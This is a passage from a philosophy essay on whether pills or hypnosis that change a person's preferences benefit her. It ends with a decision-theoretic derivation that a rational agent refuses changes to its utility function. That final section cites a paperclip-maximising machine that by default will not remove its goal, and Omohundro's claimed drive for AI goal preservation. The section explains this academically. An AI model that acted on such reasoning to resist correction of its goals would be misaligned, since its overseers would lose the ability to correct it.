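A reactive theorist still has to say how to treat a new desire once it exists. Dietz sets two tests using the case of a hypnotist who makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*, the medieval French epic.

He calls the first Post-Acquisition Benefit. Even if the hypnosis itself did the woman no good, owning the book would benefit her now that she wants it. So she has a self-interested reason to buy it, and her friends have a reason to buy it for her.

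In the other test, Bystander Benefit, a bystander knows what the hypnotist is about to do but can't stop him. If the bystander orders the book today, it will arrive after the hypnosis. Dietz finds it hard to deny that this benefits the woman, although she does not want the book yet. He thinks people attracted to the reactive view should agree, because from the bystander's position it is already settled that she will want it.

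A little algebra shows why the tests are difficult to pass. Suppose each outcome has one fixed value for the woman: 0 if she never acquires the desire, *a* if she acquires it and gets the book, and *b* if she acquires it and does not get the book. Post-Acquisition Benefit requires that *a* be greater than *b*. The reactive view is neutral about creating desires that are then satisfied, so *a* must be 0, and *b* must therefore be less than 0. This is antifrustrationism, the view that a satisfied desire is no better than no desire and a frustrated desire is bad.

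A rule that ignores implanted desires altogether sets both *a* and *b* at 0, so it fails the test. Anyone who wants a rule that passes both tests without accepting antifrustrationism must therefore deny that the outcomes have fixed values. The remaining rules do this by making an outcome's value depend on which outcome is actual, on when we ask, or on who is asking.

### Antifrustrationism and the moral ledger

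Fehige's antifrustrationism replaces S(w, p) with a score that only counts losses:

A(w, p) = − (sum of *sᵢ* over the preferences in *p* that *w* frustrates).

Peter Singer has described the idea as a moral ledger. Creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit, and satisfying the preference cancels it. The hypnotised woman has a debit until she gets her book, so both she and the bystander have a reason to order it. But the hypnotist does not benefit her by creating a debit that somebody then cancels. Antifrustrationism therefore passes both of Dietz's tests and gives the result that Fehige wants for Kate and that Hemmerich wants for Gertrude.

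On this view, Ines is still better off taking the pill, unless the theorist keeps counting the preferences it erased. Her only frustrated preference in ordinary life is the wish for a house by the sea, so that life scores −2. After the pill, she has two satisfied preferences and no frustrated ones, so she scores 0, the best possible score. If the erased preferences still count, all three are frustrated and she scores −10.

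We therefore have to decide separately whether satisfied preferences earn credit and whether erased preferences still count. The table shows Ines's score under each combination of answers.

| | Satisfied preferences add to the score | Satisfied preferences add nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Erased preferences drop out | +6 without the pill, +20 with it | −2 without the pill, 0 with it |
| Erased preferences still count | +6 without the pill, +10 with it | −2 without the pill, −10 with it |

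The pill loses only in the bottom right-hand corner, where new preferences get no credit and erased preferences still count. If new preferences get no credit but erased ones are ignored, the pill avoids a loss by deleting a frustrated preference. If erased preferences still count but new ones get credit, the 20 points of new satisfaction outweigh the 10 points of loss.

The same weakness appears in a simpler case from Hemmerich, in which a pill only deletes a preference. Beth is in prison and strongly wants to be free. She could probably escape through a secret tunnel, but another inmate offers her a pill that is certain to remove her desire for freedom permanently. Apart from this desire, she would experience about as much frustration outside prison as inside. If erased preferences no longer count, antifrustrationism implies that she should take the pill because the tunnel carries a small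 risk of failure, a conclusion Hemmerich calls absurd.

Suppose, then, that the antifrustrationist keeps counting erased preferences. The theory is now right about Ines and Beth, but wrong about Zinke's teenage girl who can't sing. Her parents might interest her in painting, and she might forget about being a pop star and paint happily for fifty years. Her old ambition would still count as frustrated, and satisfying her new preference for painting would add nothing good, so the theory implies that her parents would have done nothing for her. It also implies that putting Ines back in the orchestra after the pill could benefit her, although she no longer has any interest in playing.

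Every version of antifrustrationism has a further problem: no life can score above 0, so a perfectly satisfied life is no better for the person than never having been born, and a life with one small frustration is worse. Fehige accepts this. Singer has suggested avoiding it by adding a constant L to every life's score, so that a life counts as good if its frustration is below L. If L is 5, Ines's ordinary life scores +3 and her life after the pill scores +5. But the constant does not change which life scores higher, and Hemmerich reports that Singer himself concedes it seems ad hoc.

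Hemmerich raises a related difficulty with the case of Anna, who is depressed and has lost every desire except to lie in bed all day, which she does. She gets the highest possible score under antifrustrationism, and also under a rule that measures the share of her preference strength that is satisfied. Hemmerich concludes more generally that if new satisfied desires never benefit anyone, nothing can make Anna better off, because she has no unsatisfied desires. If new satisfied desires do benefit people, then Gertrude's desire to live past 70 benefits her too.

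A theorist who has to choose between these results should probably accept the one about Gertrude, because it is easier to believe that an elderly woman gains slightly from a harmless desire than that recovering from depression would do Anna no good.

Dietz also doubts that antifrustrationism is a reactive view in spirit. Antifrustrationists think we should minimise frustration whether or not people care about minimising it, much as negative hedonists think we should minimise pain. Frustration is therefore an objective evil on this view, just as satisfaction is an objective good on the proactive view. Antifrustrationism then loses much of its appeal for someone who adopted the reactive view because it seemed more subjective.

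### Actualism

Actualism counts satisfied desires in a life's favour, but it judges every possible life by the desires the person has in the actual world. If Ines declines the pill, actualism judges both lives by her original preferences. Her ordinary life scores +6 and the life she would have had after the pill scores −10, so she was right to decline. If she takes it, actualism judges both lives by the preferences the pill gives her. Her new life scores +20 and the life she gave up scores −20, so she was right to take it.

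Actualism avoids the contradiction in Parfit's choice between the party and *King Lear*, since Ines makes only one choice and so only one set of preferences is actual. But actualism can't help her decide, because whichever choice she makes will turn out to have been the better one. St. Jules imagines a second pill that reverses the first. Someone who took both might judge that the first pill was a mistake, though he didn't think so while only the first was in effect.

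Actualism passes Dietz's tests. The hypnotised woman's desire for the book is one of her actual desires, so buying the book benefits her, and so does ordering it in advance. Dietz points out that an actualist can even deny that the hypnosis benefits her. Judged by her actual desires, she would have been just as well off if the hypnotist had bought her the book without hypnotising her, so the benefit comes from the book alone.

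This does not apply to Ines. Without the pill, she would not watch the quiz show or collect bus tickets. If she actually takes the pill, actualism therefore implies that it has raised her score from −20 to +20.

The explanation of why the hypnosis adds nothing is also hard to believe, because it implies that the woman would have benefited from a book she did not want. Eden Lin, whom Dietz cites, goes further and argues that actualism can imply that someone would have been well off in a world that frustrated every desire she had there. If Ines has in fact taken the pill, actualism gives a score of +20 to a life in which she kept her original preferences, lost her sister and her cello, never got the house, and had to watch quiz shows and collect bus tickets every day.

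### Counting only present preferences

Perhaps Barry's "actually" should mean "now", so that we judge a life by the preferences the person has when we judge it. Before Ines takes the pill, her present preferences give +6 for her ordinary life and −10 for life after the pill, so she should refuse. A reactive theorist wants this result, and it gives Ines advice she can use.

An hour after she swallows the pill, however, she prefers quiz shows and bus tickets, so her new life now scores +20 and her old one −20. Counting only present preferences therefore implies that the pill makes her life worse when judged at noon but better when judged at one o'clock. Dietz objects that how well a whole life goes should not depend on when someone judges it, if all the facts about the life stay the same.

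The rule also gives poor advice about ordinary changes of preference. Under the rule, saving for a pension does no good to a young man who doesn't care about his old age, even if he knows he will want the money later. Likewise, the bystander who orders *The Song of Roland* before the hypnosis does the woman no good at the time, so the rule fails Bystander Benefit.

*The Desire Machine* argues more broadly that judging changes by a person's present desires is too conservative. People tend to bring about what they want, so a person who stops wanting something becomes less likely to get it. Almost any change therefore looks like a loss by her present desires, and children would make a mistake by growing out of their childhood ambitions. Judging changes by the desires the person has afterwards favours whichever desires are easiest to satisfy. By that standard, coming to want to do woodworking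 is better than coming to want to go to Mars, and coming to want everything that actually happens is better than either. The essay describes an imaginary machine much like Zinke's, and adds that its users would lose any motive to act and become lethargic.

The pension example suggests how to repair the rule. The young man will want money in old age whatever he does today, but Ines will want bus tickets only if she takes the pill. St. Jules uses this difference to answer the objection that refusing the pill neglects one's future self. Someone who ignores his old age is unfair to attitudes he will have. If he refuses the pill, he will never have the attitudes it would have caused, so he isn't neglecting them.

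### The choice-relative rule

Dietz turns this difference into a rule that passes both tests. Satisfying a desire benefits a person, from the perspective of a given evaluator at a given time, only if the desire's existence does not depend on what that evaluator does at that time. When the hypnotist decides whether to hypnotise the woman, he must ignore the desire he would create. The bystander should count it, because he has no influence over whether she will have it. Once the hypnosis is over, the hypnotist should count it too, since he can no longer affect whether it came into existence.

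We can apply it to two cases, one in which Ines is deciding whether to take the pill and one in which a nurse is deciding whether to slip the pill into her tea.

| Who is judging | Ordinary life | Life after the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Ines, deciding whether to take it | +6 | −10 |
| The nurse, deciding whether to give it to her | +6 | −10 |
| Ines, when the nurse is deciding | +6 | +10 |
| A friend who has no influence on the decision | +6 | +10 |
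| Ines or the nurse, looking back afterwards | +6 | +10 |

The people who control the pill get the answer that a reactive theorist hopes for. Everyone else also counts the 20 points of new satisfaction, because none of Ines's preferences depends on what they do. That brings her life after the pill to +10, so they favour the pill, as the standard theory does. Her friend should hope that she takes it. The nurse should not give it to her but, having done so, should later regard that as a benefit to her.

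Dietz considers the disagreement between Ines and the nurse particularly damaging. If the nurse has the pill and Ines knows about it, the nurse should think the pill would do Ines no good, while Ines should think it would be good for her. The reactive view was attractive partly because it protected people from having alien preferences imposed on them. But under the choice-relative rule, the victim should welcome the change if somebody else controls it.

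The rule also makes a person's welfare depend on how much influence others have over what they want. Close friends and relatives can often change our preferences in ways that strangers usually can't. If Ines's sister could talk her into a passion for bus tickets but her neighbour couldn't, the two might reach different conclusions about how well the same life would go for her, and both would be correct under the rule.

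Dietz designed the rule for the creation of desires, but Ines's pill also erases some. The table counts her original preferences in both lives, whoever is judging, because they exist before anyone decides about the pill. If erased preferences count for nothing, her life after the pill scores +20 for everyone else but 0 for whoever controls the pill. That 0 is still below the +6 for her ordinary life. But for someone whose ordinary life scored −3, taking the pill would score higher, even though all it offered was the removal of everything she cared about.

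### Whether any rule is worth its cost

St. Jules agrees with Barry that welfare depends on the attitudes people already have, and thinks a suitable theory can show why the pill is bad for the person who takes it. The theory must count some of the original attitudes as less satisfied after the pill and treat this as a loss. It must also prevent the new attitudes from fully making up for that loss. These two conditions make the pill score lower in the bottom right-hand corner of the table of Ines's scores. St. Jules sketches several ways of meeting them, including an actualist version and one that counts only attitudes that will exist whatever we choose, and leaves the full defence to a later piece. The actualist version still has the problem that whichever choice Ines makes, the theory counts it as the right one. The other version is close to Dietz's rule and, like that rule, gives results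 that depend on who is choosing.

St. Jules also considers a compromise, in which new satisfactions can outweigh the loss of old attachments only if the net gain exceeds some threshold. Ines gains 14 points on the standard score, so a threshold of 20 would protect her from this pill, but not from one that gave her two preferences of strength 20, for a gain of 34. Unless preferences have a maximum strength, some pill will produce a gain above any given threshold. St. Jules rejects the compromise because it still imposes other people's attitudes on the person.

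None of these rules seems to me to block the pill without a drawback that should trouble a preference theorist. Antifrustrationism blocks it only if erased preferences count, and it then implies that the girl gains nothing from fifty years of happy painting. Ines gets no guidance from actualism. Counting only present preferences guides her well about the pill but guides the young man badly about his pension. Dietz's rule is the best guide for the person holding the pill, but it makes a person's welfare depend on the observer. That would be less of a problem in a rule about what people have reason to do, since reasons already differ between people. Dale Dorsey has proposed such a rule.

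Whether the proactive view is worth accepting also depends on the kind of pill. When a pill only creates a preference, the view is fairly easy to accept. It means agreeing that Kate gains a little from a red tree and Gertrude gains a little from having passed 70, which is odd but harms nobody. I find that easier to accept than the claim that Anna has nothing to gain from recovery.

When the pill replaces preferences, as it does for Ines, the standard verdict is much harder to accept. But the reactive slogan is poorly suited to such cases, because it concerns the creation of satisfied desires, not the destruction of old ones. To explain Ines's loss, a theorist has to claim that her love for her sister and for music should still count after she has stopped feeling it. That is plausible for those two attachments but much less so for every ambition she had at the age of five, so the theory would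 need some way to distinguish preferences a person has outgrown from preferences somebody has taken from her.

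## Counting only preferences that are endorsed, informed or properly formed

Unlike Dietz's rule and its rivals, which sort preferences by when they exist, other repairs sort them by quality. For example, a repair might count only preferences that concern a person's life as a whole, that she wants to have, or that she would keep if she knew all the relevant facts. If Ines's passion for bus tickets fails such a test, a theorist can leave it out of Ines's score without a rule about timing.

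A filter may, however, bring in something other than preferences. Parfit calls a preference theory "purely descriptive" because what is good for someone depends on what she wants, or would want if she knew the ordinary facts about her options. An objective-list theory starts from claims about what is good. Parfit illustrates the border between them with Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian. Sidgwick considered the view that a person's good is whatever he would want if he foresaw all the consequences of his choices. He rejected this in favour of what the person would want if his desires were "in harmony with reason". This requires judging which desires are reasonable, so the theory is no longer purely descriptive.

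Passing Parfit's check is not quite enough, because a theorist could describe a filter without mentioning value and still have no reason to adopt it except a concern for autonomy. Zinke suspected this of the rule that gives priority to existing preferences.

### Preferences about a life as a whole

Parfit's own solution is to count only global preferences. In his drug case, the woman would prefer not to become an addict and would later prefer to be cured. Those preferences count, but her desire each morning for an injection does not, because she has already taken those desires into account in deciding whether she wants to be an addict. On this view, the drug is bad for her however strong the desires are.

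Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, finds it hard to tell which preferences are global. Parfit's desire as a young man to become a philosopher was a very big one, but it was not about his whole life. Parfit also counts desires about a part of one's life "considered as a whole", but the woman can consider this morning's injection as a whole, so her desire for it would count as global too. We might instead call a desire global if it does not conflict with any higher-order desire. That comes close to ignoring desires the person would rather not have, an approach Parfit rejected because it implies that great pain is not bad for anyone.

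Even with a clear definition, the repair relies on Parfit's assumption that the woman would prefer not to be an addict whether or not he injects her. A stronger drug could remove her regret and make her want, on the whole, to lead an addict's life. She would then globally prefer whichever life she was leading. When preferences conflict in this way, as with the party and *King Lear*, Parfit goes by the stronger one, so the drug's maker need only make the new global preference stronger than the old. Ines's pill could do the same by adding a wish, stronger than any global preference she has now, for a whole life of quiz shows and bus tickets.

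Parfit also favours global preferences because they let him prefer fifty superb years to an endless life that is barely worth living. Heathwood replies with a sequence of lives. The second life lasts twice as long as the first, and each year of it is 95 per cent as good. Its total value is 1.9 times as large, and it seems clearly better. If we repeat the step about 90 times, each life seems better than the one before, but a year of the last is only 1 per cent as good as a year of the first. Someone who prefers every life to its predecessor but prefers the first to the last has circular preferences, like the buyer of Christmas ornaments. A critic can still deny that every life is better than the one before, but it is hard to say where the sequence fails.

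Counting only global preferences also revives the problem of self-sacrifice, which summing avoids. In a case Heathwood discusses elsewhere, a man diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five strangers. He does what he prefers overall, so a theory that counts only that preference implies that he acted in his own best interest.

A theory that counts only global preferences is still a preference theory, because it includes no standard for which lives are worth wanting. It therefore gives no reason to reject a pill that changes what someone wants from her life as a whole.

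### Desires of genuine attraction

Heathwood thinks the drug case doesn't need a repair, because Parfit has misdescribed it. Parfit stipulates that the injections give no pleasure, but he also holds that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. The woman strongly wants the injection, knows she is getting it, and goes on wanting it while it happens, so by Parfit's own account she should enjoy it. (Parfit might answer that she wants only the injection, and not the way it feels.) Heathwood adds that the word "addiction" biases our judgement, since psychologists define addiction by the distress or harm it causes, and Parfit has excluded both. Without the label, the case resembles a taste for coffee every morning. The woman does wish she were not an addict, but Heathwood compares this to the guilt that a severe religious upbringing can make people feel about innocent pleasures.

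A year earlier, *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) had proposed a filter based on two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get. In the other sense, she wants only what genuinely attracts her and what she views with some enthusiasm. Heathwood holds that only desires of this second kind, those of genuine attraction, bear on welfare. He takes an example from Justin Gosling, who longs for a country walk but goes, with a sinking heart, to comfort a depressed acquaintance. Gosling chose the visit freely, so he wanted it in the behavioural sense, but it didn't appeal to him at all.

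The filter gives different results depending on how the woman wants the drug. She may reach for the syringe without enthusiasm, like Warren Quinn's "Radio Man", whose strange condition makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. Her desire is then merely behavioural, and satisfying it does her no good. If the drug really appeals to her each morning, satisfying her desire does benefit her, and Heathwood accepts this as the right result.

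It also helps with desires that are satisfied from the start. Heathwood borrows the example of Lois, who overhears museum visitors saying how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and realises that she doesn't want that either. Measured by what she would choose, this desire is one of the strongest she has all day, yet the day is no better for her than if she had heard nothing. Heathwood's explanation is that she can't get worked up about something she knows won't happen. The same approach works for Gertrude, who at 80 forms the desire to have lived past 70. Her desire doesn't count if she is indifferent to having got there, but it does if the thought delights her, in which case it is much easier to believe that she gains something.

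A pill can pass this filter by making the new things it causes you to want attractive to you. Heathwood describes such a pill. A billionaire offers you a "Brand-New Life" in a city, a career and a circle of friends that don't appeal to you now, on condition that you never go back. A "complacency pill" will gradually make you want all of it and stop missing what you left. Your present life is good but has its frustrations, and the new life would satisfy far more of your desires. Heathwood says he wouldn't even contemplate accepting, but he believes that accepting would benefit him more. He therefore denies premise 6 of the pill argument, which says that in some such cases the pill does not make the person better off. He also denies that refusing would be irrational, because he agrees with Parfit that it can be rational to aim at things other than your own welfare.

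This is the filter that most plausibly belongs in a preference theory. Railton's internalism ties a person's good to what she would find "compelling or attractive", and those words describe attraction better than a disposition to act. But the filter brings the theory close to hedonism, since Heathwood also thinks that being attracted to something while believing it is happening amounts to taking pleasure in it. The theory and hedonism still differ when the belief is false. The filter also implies, as Heathwood accepts, that a perfectly cool chess player, who tries to win but doesn't mind losing, gains nothing from winning or from anything else.

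### Preferences that a person wants to have

Ines may not want to want bus tickets. A theorist can use such second-order preferences in two ways, which have different weaknesses.

One way to count Ines's preferences about her own preferences is to add them to the sum with the rest, so that changing her tastes frustrates her wish to keep them. Zinke answered that the pill could change the wish first, but allowed an exception for a preference that protects itself. Suppose Ines has a preference of strength *s* that nobody interfere with any of her preferences, including this one. Her ordinary life satisfies it and scores 6 + *s*. The pill frustrates it, so her life after the pill scores 20 − *s*. The pill still wins whenever *s* is less than 7. If the two preferences the pill gives her had strength 20 instead of 10, it would win whenever *s* was less than 17. A self-protecting preference therefore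 means the pill has to create stronger preferences to win, but doesn't rule the pill out. Zinke also doubts whether a preference about itself makes sense.

The other way is to use second-order preferences as a filter and count only the preferences Ines endorses. A preference she would rather not have then adds nothing to the score, however strong it is. This version has to account for Parfit's point about pain. A theorist could make an exception and say that pain is bad for us whether or not we endorse our dislike of it, but that adds an element of hedonism to the theory. This version also has to account for a pill that makes Ines both want bus tickets and endorse wanting them.

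We might reply that the endorsement has to be her own, and one produced by a pill isn't. Noggle (1995) tries to draw this distinction in *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*. A psychologist kidnaps Jack and conditions him to have a strong urge to bark at anyone wearing a necktie. Jill also wants to bark at people wearing neckties, but she wants to show respect, because in her culture mourners wear ties and people greet them by barking. Not getting what they want might distress both of them, so Noggle supposes that a drug prevents the distress. It still seems good for Jill to get what she wants, but not for Jack. Noggle calls Jack's desire "alien" and Jill's "authentic".

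Conditioning doesn't always produce alien desires. Hansel wishes he were less distractible and has himself conditioned to want to work when he is at work, and most people would regard the resulting desire as his own. But consent alone doesn't make a conditioned desire someone's own. Gretel consents to further conditioning because a psychologist has already conditioned her to want it. A pill can satisfy a consent requirement in the same way if an earlier pill makes the person want to take it.

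Noggle therefore looks at how the desire arises. Ordinarily, someone who wants one thing and believes that another will promote it comes to want the other thing too. Jill's desire to bark arises this way. Jack's urge would make sense if he believed, say, that people in ties enjoy farm-animal impressions, but he doesn't. Noggle proposes that the conditioning gave him a "quasi-belief", a state that produces desires as a belief does but does not combine with his other beliefs. Jack can't find it by introspection, reasoning won't remove it, and he needn't be willing to assert its content. Noggle had a quasi-belief himself after cutting his hand opening a box. A week later he pulled back from a knife, although he still thought the risk of using one was small. On his analysis, an alien desire is one that a quasi-belief produces.

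This gives a purely descriptive meaning to the idea that a desire comes from outside the self. It also shows that a better pill would have to give Kate a sincere belief, for example that red trees bring good fortune, which she would defend in argument and connect with her other beliefs. Her wish for a red tree near the Opera House would then arise in the same way as Jill's desire, and we could exclude it only by objecting that the belief is false.

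### Informed preferences

Many preference theorists already exclude preferences that rest on mistakes. Richard Brandt (1979) counts only the desires that survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Railton asks what a fully informed and rational version of a person would want her actual self to want. Arneson counts the preferences someone would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with full information and no errors of reasoning.

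These filters deal with the pill that works by deceiving Kate, but they don't obviously deal with the other cases. Parfit's addict knows exactly what the drug does, and Ines could learn everything about bus tickets without losing interest in them. Learning that a pill caused her interest might put her off, just as someone might be put off his religion by learning that he holds it only because of where he was born. But it might not, and a pill could make the interest strong enough to survive the discovery. Zinke notes that her argument for sometimes changing people's preferences applies to ideal preferences as well as actual ones.

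The harder problem is whether Ines's ideal self from before or after the pill should judge. Fully informed, she would presumably choose her sister and her cello before taking it, but would choose the quiz show afterwards. If information changes neither set of preferences, her four scores stay the same. Idealising removes mistakes from each point of view but gives no way to choose between them.

We might hope for a single judge who understands both, from what Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls a "birds-eye point of view". She would grasp, for instance, what the religious life is like for the person she would be if she chose it, and what various secular lives are like for the people she would be if she chose those. But knowing what a life is like from the inside may require having the tastes of the person who lives it. The judge would then have to share both the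 changed Ines's passion for collecting bus tickets and the original Ines's indifference to it. If she only knows about these attitudes and has neither, it is unclear why she would prefer one life to the other, or why her preference would express what is good for Ines.

A theorist could count the preferences that Ines's ideal self would have had before the pill. This is better than counting whatever Ines wants at present, because a young man who vividly understood his old age might well come to care about his pension. But neither better information nor greater preference satisfaction explains why the earlier self should have authority over the later one. The natural reason is that people should direct their own development, which is a claim about autonomy. A theorist who says instead that no truly rational person would want to collect bus tickets is taking Sidgwick's step of judging what is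 worth wanting.

### How the preference came about

The problem with the pill may be how the new preferences were formed. Rosati objected to hypnosis and indoctrination because they make a person fit some good, when her good ought to fit her. To filter preferences this way, we need to know what about her the good should fit. If it is the preferences she already has, this is the reactive view again. If it is something deeper, such as her temperament or talents, a pill could change that too, and turn a restless person into one well suited to quiet evenings with a quiz show. A theorist might insist that her original nature still sets the standard, but then something could be good for her because it suits a nature she no longer has, even if nothing in her present attitudes favours it.

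Jon Elster raised a similar problem about preferences that no one has implanted. The fox in Aesop's fable can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In a 1982 chapter, *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, Elster asks why satisfying wants should be the test of a just arrangement when the available options may have shaped those wants. By that test, the fox loses nothing if he is kept from the grapes, since he no longer wants them. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. The preface to a later edition of Elster's book *Sour Grapes* distinguishes two complaints. The first is that if people's preferences adapted without limit, we couldn't use the theory to decide what to do. This complaint applies equally to Zinke's machine. The second is that satisfying an adapted preference doesn't seem good enough, because the fox would have done better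 with the grapes.

Elster objects to adjustments that happen without the person's awareness, but not to deliberate "character planning", in which she sets out to want what she can have. As a filter for pills, this distinction gives uneven results. Beth's pill responds to the prison walls around her, but if she takes it to stop herself longing for freedom, she is planning her character, as is someone who knowingly plugs into Zinke's machine. The nurse's pill changes Ines without her awareness, but it isn't a case of sour grapes, since her sister and her orchestra were within reach. Widening the filter to exclude every preference produced by a hidden influence would rule out the nurse's pill, but also much of what people absorb in childhood, such as a fondness for the food they grew up with.

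The economist Amartya Sen observes that people who live in lasting poverty or under someone else's domination may scale down their hopes in order to survive. A measure based on desire or contentment can then understate their hardship. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in India who had not regarded malnutrition or low pay as a wrong done to them, because they had never known anything else. Both thinkers assess lives by capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be, instead of looking for a better way to filter preferences. Nussbaum also lists the central capabilities. This approach explains directly why the women are badly off, but it relies on an objective standard.

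A preference theorist could avoid that standard by discarding the adapted preferences and keeping the rest, but this would treat deprived people oddly. Suppose a woman who has lived in poverty all her life has learned to hope for nothing more than a second blanket. If her wish doesn't count because poverty shaped it, then satisfying it does not in itself benefit her. Sen is worried about the many other things she lacks, and discarding her wish for a blanket does not make the score count any of them.

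Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) that philosophers have been too quick to condemn such preferences, many of which are fully rational and worth pursuing. On his account, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, even if she never reflects on it. The fox's preference may fail this test, because he has talked himself into a false belief about the grapes. The woman's wish for a blanket passes easily. The test still depends on what people would want, but it applies to the person as she is after the change. If a pill produced both a preference and a disposition to endorse it, that preference would therefore pass too.

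### Caring about which preferences one has

Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, argues that preferences can't serve as a neutral public measure of welfare, even if we exclude the ones that come from ignorance, coercion or oppression. He criticises Arneson's proposal that a state should measure each citizen's welfare by her ideally informed preferences about her own life. Arneson recommends this measure because it respects each person's view of her own good and takes no side between rival views. He calls the good on this conception "an empty basket", which each person fills for herself.

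Voorhoeve distinguishes two kinds of preference. Limited preferences rank a person's possible situations while her tastes and values stay the same. Extended preferences rank combinations of a situation and a set of tastes and values, so they cover what she would like to become. He holds that a measure of welfare must include extended preferences because commitments involve them. Being a friend includes being prepared to keep the friendship alive, and being an artist includes wanting to go on caring about art. Someone who ranked possible preferences only by how easily she could satisfy them, as Rawls's bare person does, would not be committed to anything.

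Voorhoeve discusses Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker with a banker's values. He scores each prospect from 0, for the worst combination of life and values Paul can imagine, to 1, for the best. Paul's preferences over gambles determine the scores in between. By his values as an artist, Paul's present life scores 0.8 and becoming a successful banker scores 0.3. If he became a successful banker, he would give that life a 1.

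If we judge each life by the values Paul would have in it, becoming a banker improves his welfare from 0.8 to 1. This measure gives no weight to his wish to remain someone who cares about art. It even treats resources that would help him lose his values as worth more to him than resources that would help him keep them. If we judge by his present values instead, becoming a banker lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3. But if he does change and someone later offers to turn him back into an artist, this measure counts that as an improvement, although Paul now disagrees and no longer holds the values used to judge it. Averaging his values over time has both faults. If Paul was an artist for 30 years and has been a banker for 10, the average implies that evening classes in art appreciation would do him good, even though he sees no point in them.

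One objection to comparing 0.8 with 1 is that gambles give no common unit for two sets of preferences, since each of Paul's sets of values has its own 0 and 1. A pill that made someone regard her present life as the best possible would automatically give her the top score. A preference theorist could reject the common scale, but a public measure has to assess how much the change benefits or harms Paul.

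None of the earlier filters helps here, because Voorhoeve assumes that Paul is well informed, has reflected, and has not suffered coercion, oppression or a lack of options. Brandt had already argued that changing preferences undermine the measure, and Voorhoeve shows which changes do so. If a hedonist plans a fish dinner for her birthday but prefers steak when the day comes, only her limited preferences have changed. She still ranks everything by the pleasure it brings, so we can choose the dinner by that standard. The difficulty begins when a person changes her mind about what kind of person it is good to be, which is also when she most needs the measure to respect her own view.

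Voorhoeve proposes a list instead: health, leisure, wealth, family and friends, success in one's main projects, the development of one's abilities, and the conditions people need to keep or develop the values they want to have. He chooses goods that people with very different values can recognise as important, so the list is less partisan than one philosopher's account of the good life. It gives everyone the same weights, and Ines might not agree with them. Voorhoeve replies that once her view can change, no preference measure fully respects it either. By a list like this, her pill deprives her of a close relationship with her sister and an ability she had worked to develop, and being glad of the change doesn't cancel those losses. The version that gives her marine biology would be much better for her by this standard, because it replaces one developed ability with another.

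## Why an agent would refuse to have its preferences changed

Ines can decide whether to take the pill without settling what her welfare consists in. She wants to stay close to her sister and keep playing in the orchestra, and the pill would end both. Decision theory, the study of how an agent with given preferences and beliefs should choose, provides a general form of this argument for refusing. The argument depends on what her present preferences are about, so it would hold even if her new preferences made her much better off.

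### Gandhi and the murder pill

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made the argument well known through a story about Gandhi. *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives a short version. Gandhi doesn't want people to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill. If he knows what the pill does, he will refuse it, because he expects that he would go on to murder people and he regards those deaths as bad. He would refuse even if the pill would leave him content, with every wish fulfilled.

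The entry applies the same reasoning to a machine that always takes the action it expects to produce the most paperclips. If the machine removed this goal from itself, it would make fewer paperclips later, so by default it won't remove it. The goal has no moral value, but like Gandhi's, it concerns something the agent's later actions will affect.

In *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*, the blogger erratio (2010) compares Gandhi with a man called Charlie, who is severely depressed and certain that life is meaningless and will never improve. Charlie refuses a pill that would permanently cure him, because he doesn't want to live under the delusion that everything is fine. His reasoning resembles Gandhi's, and erratio asks why people feel differently about the two refusals. Part of the answer must be that we agree with Gandhi about murder but not with Charlie about life. Unlike Gandhi's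 pill, Charlie's would also correct a mistake if he is wrong about life.

### The derivation

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Let U₀ represent the agent's present preferences and U₁ the preferences the pill would give it. If the agent refuses, it will later choose the act *a₀*, which has the highest expected U₀ of all the acts open to it. If it takes the pill, it will choose *a₁*, which has the highest expected U₁. The agent has to compare these two futures now, by U₀. Since *a₀* is the best act by that standard and *a₁* is merely one of the acts available,

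E[U₀(*a₀*)] ≥ E[U₀(*a₁*)].

Refusing is therefore at least as good as accepting, and strictly better unless *a₁* is also one of the best acts by U₀. If the change would never affect what the agent does, the agent has no reason to prefer either option.

For Ines, U₀ is the satisfaction score with her original preferences held fixed. Her ordinary life scores +6 and her life after the pill scores −10, so she should refuse the pill, which would lower her score by 16. Her life after the pill would score +20 by her new preferences, but U₀ does not use those.

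She should take the pill only if it comes with something worth more than 16 by her original preferences. The house by the sea is not enough, since it would raise the score of her life after the pill only from −10 to −6. Suppose she has a sick niece whom she wants cured, with strength 9, and the family cannot afford the treatment. Her ordinary life now scores 6 − 9 = −3. If the pill's maker will pay for the cure, her life after the pill scores −10 + 9 = −1, so she should take it. If her wish for the cure had strength 7, her ordinary life would score −1 and her life after the pill −3, so she should refuse.

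A large payment into her own bank account would be worth little by her original preferences, because she would spend it on bus tickets after taking the pill. The payment has to go to something she cares about now, and she must have no control over it once she has taken the pill.

### What the derivation assumes

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out two conditions for the argument. The agent must be concerned only with maximising its utility function, and it must be intelligent enough to predict that an action will alter that function. Either condition can fail, and the argument also needs several assumptions that are easier to overlook.

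In 2008, Steve Omohundro claimed that any sufficiently intelligent system would have a drive to preserve its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalise this claim in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They describe an "ignorant" agent that judges the future by its present utility function but assumes that it will keep acting as it does now even if it modifies itself. They prove that such an agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage itself by accident. Ines would make the same mistake if she assumed that she would keep visiting her sister after taking the pill.

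An agent that predicts the danger may still be unable to avoid it. Arbital points out that a less capable agent may want stable preferences without knowing which changes to itself would preserve them. It would then have to give up improving itself or risk changing its preferences.

The pill must also have no other effects. If it cured Ines's arthritis, she could do things after taking it that she cannot do now. The act *a₁* might then be unavailable to her if she refuses, and the inequality would not follow.

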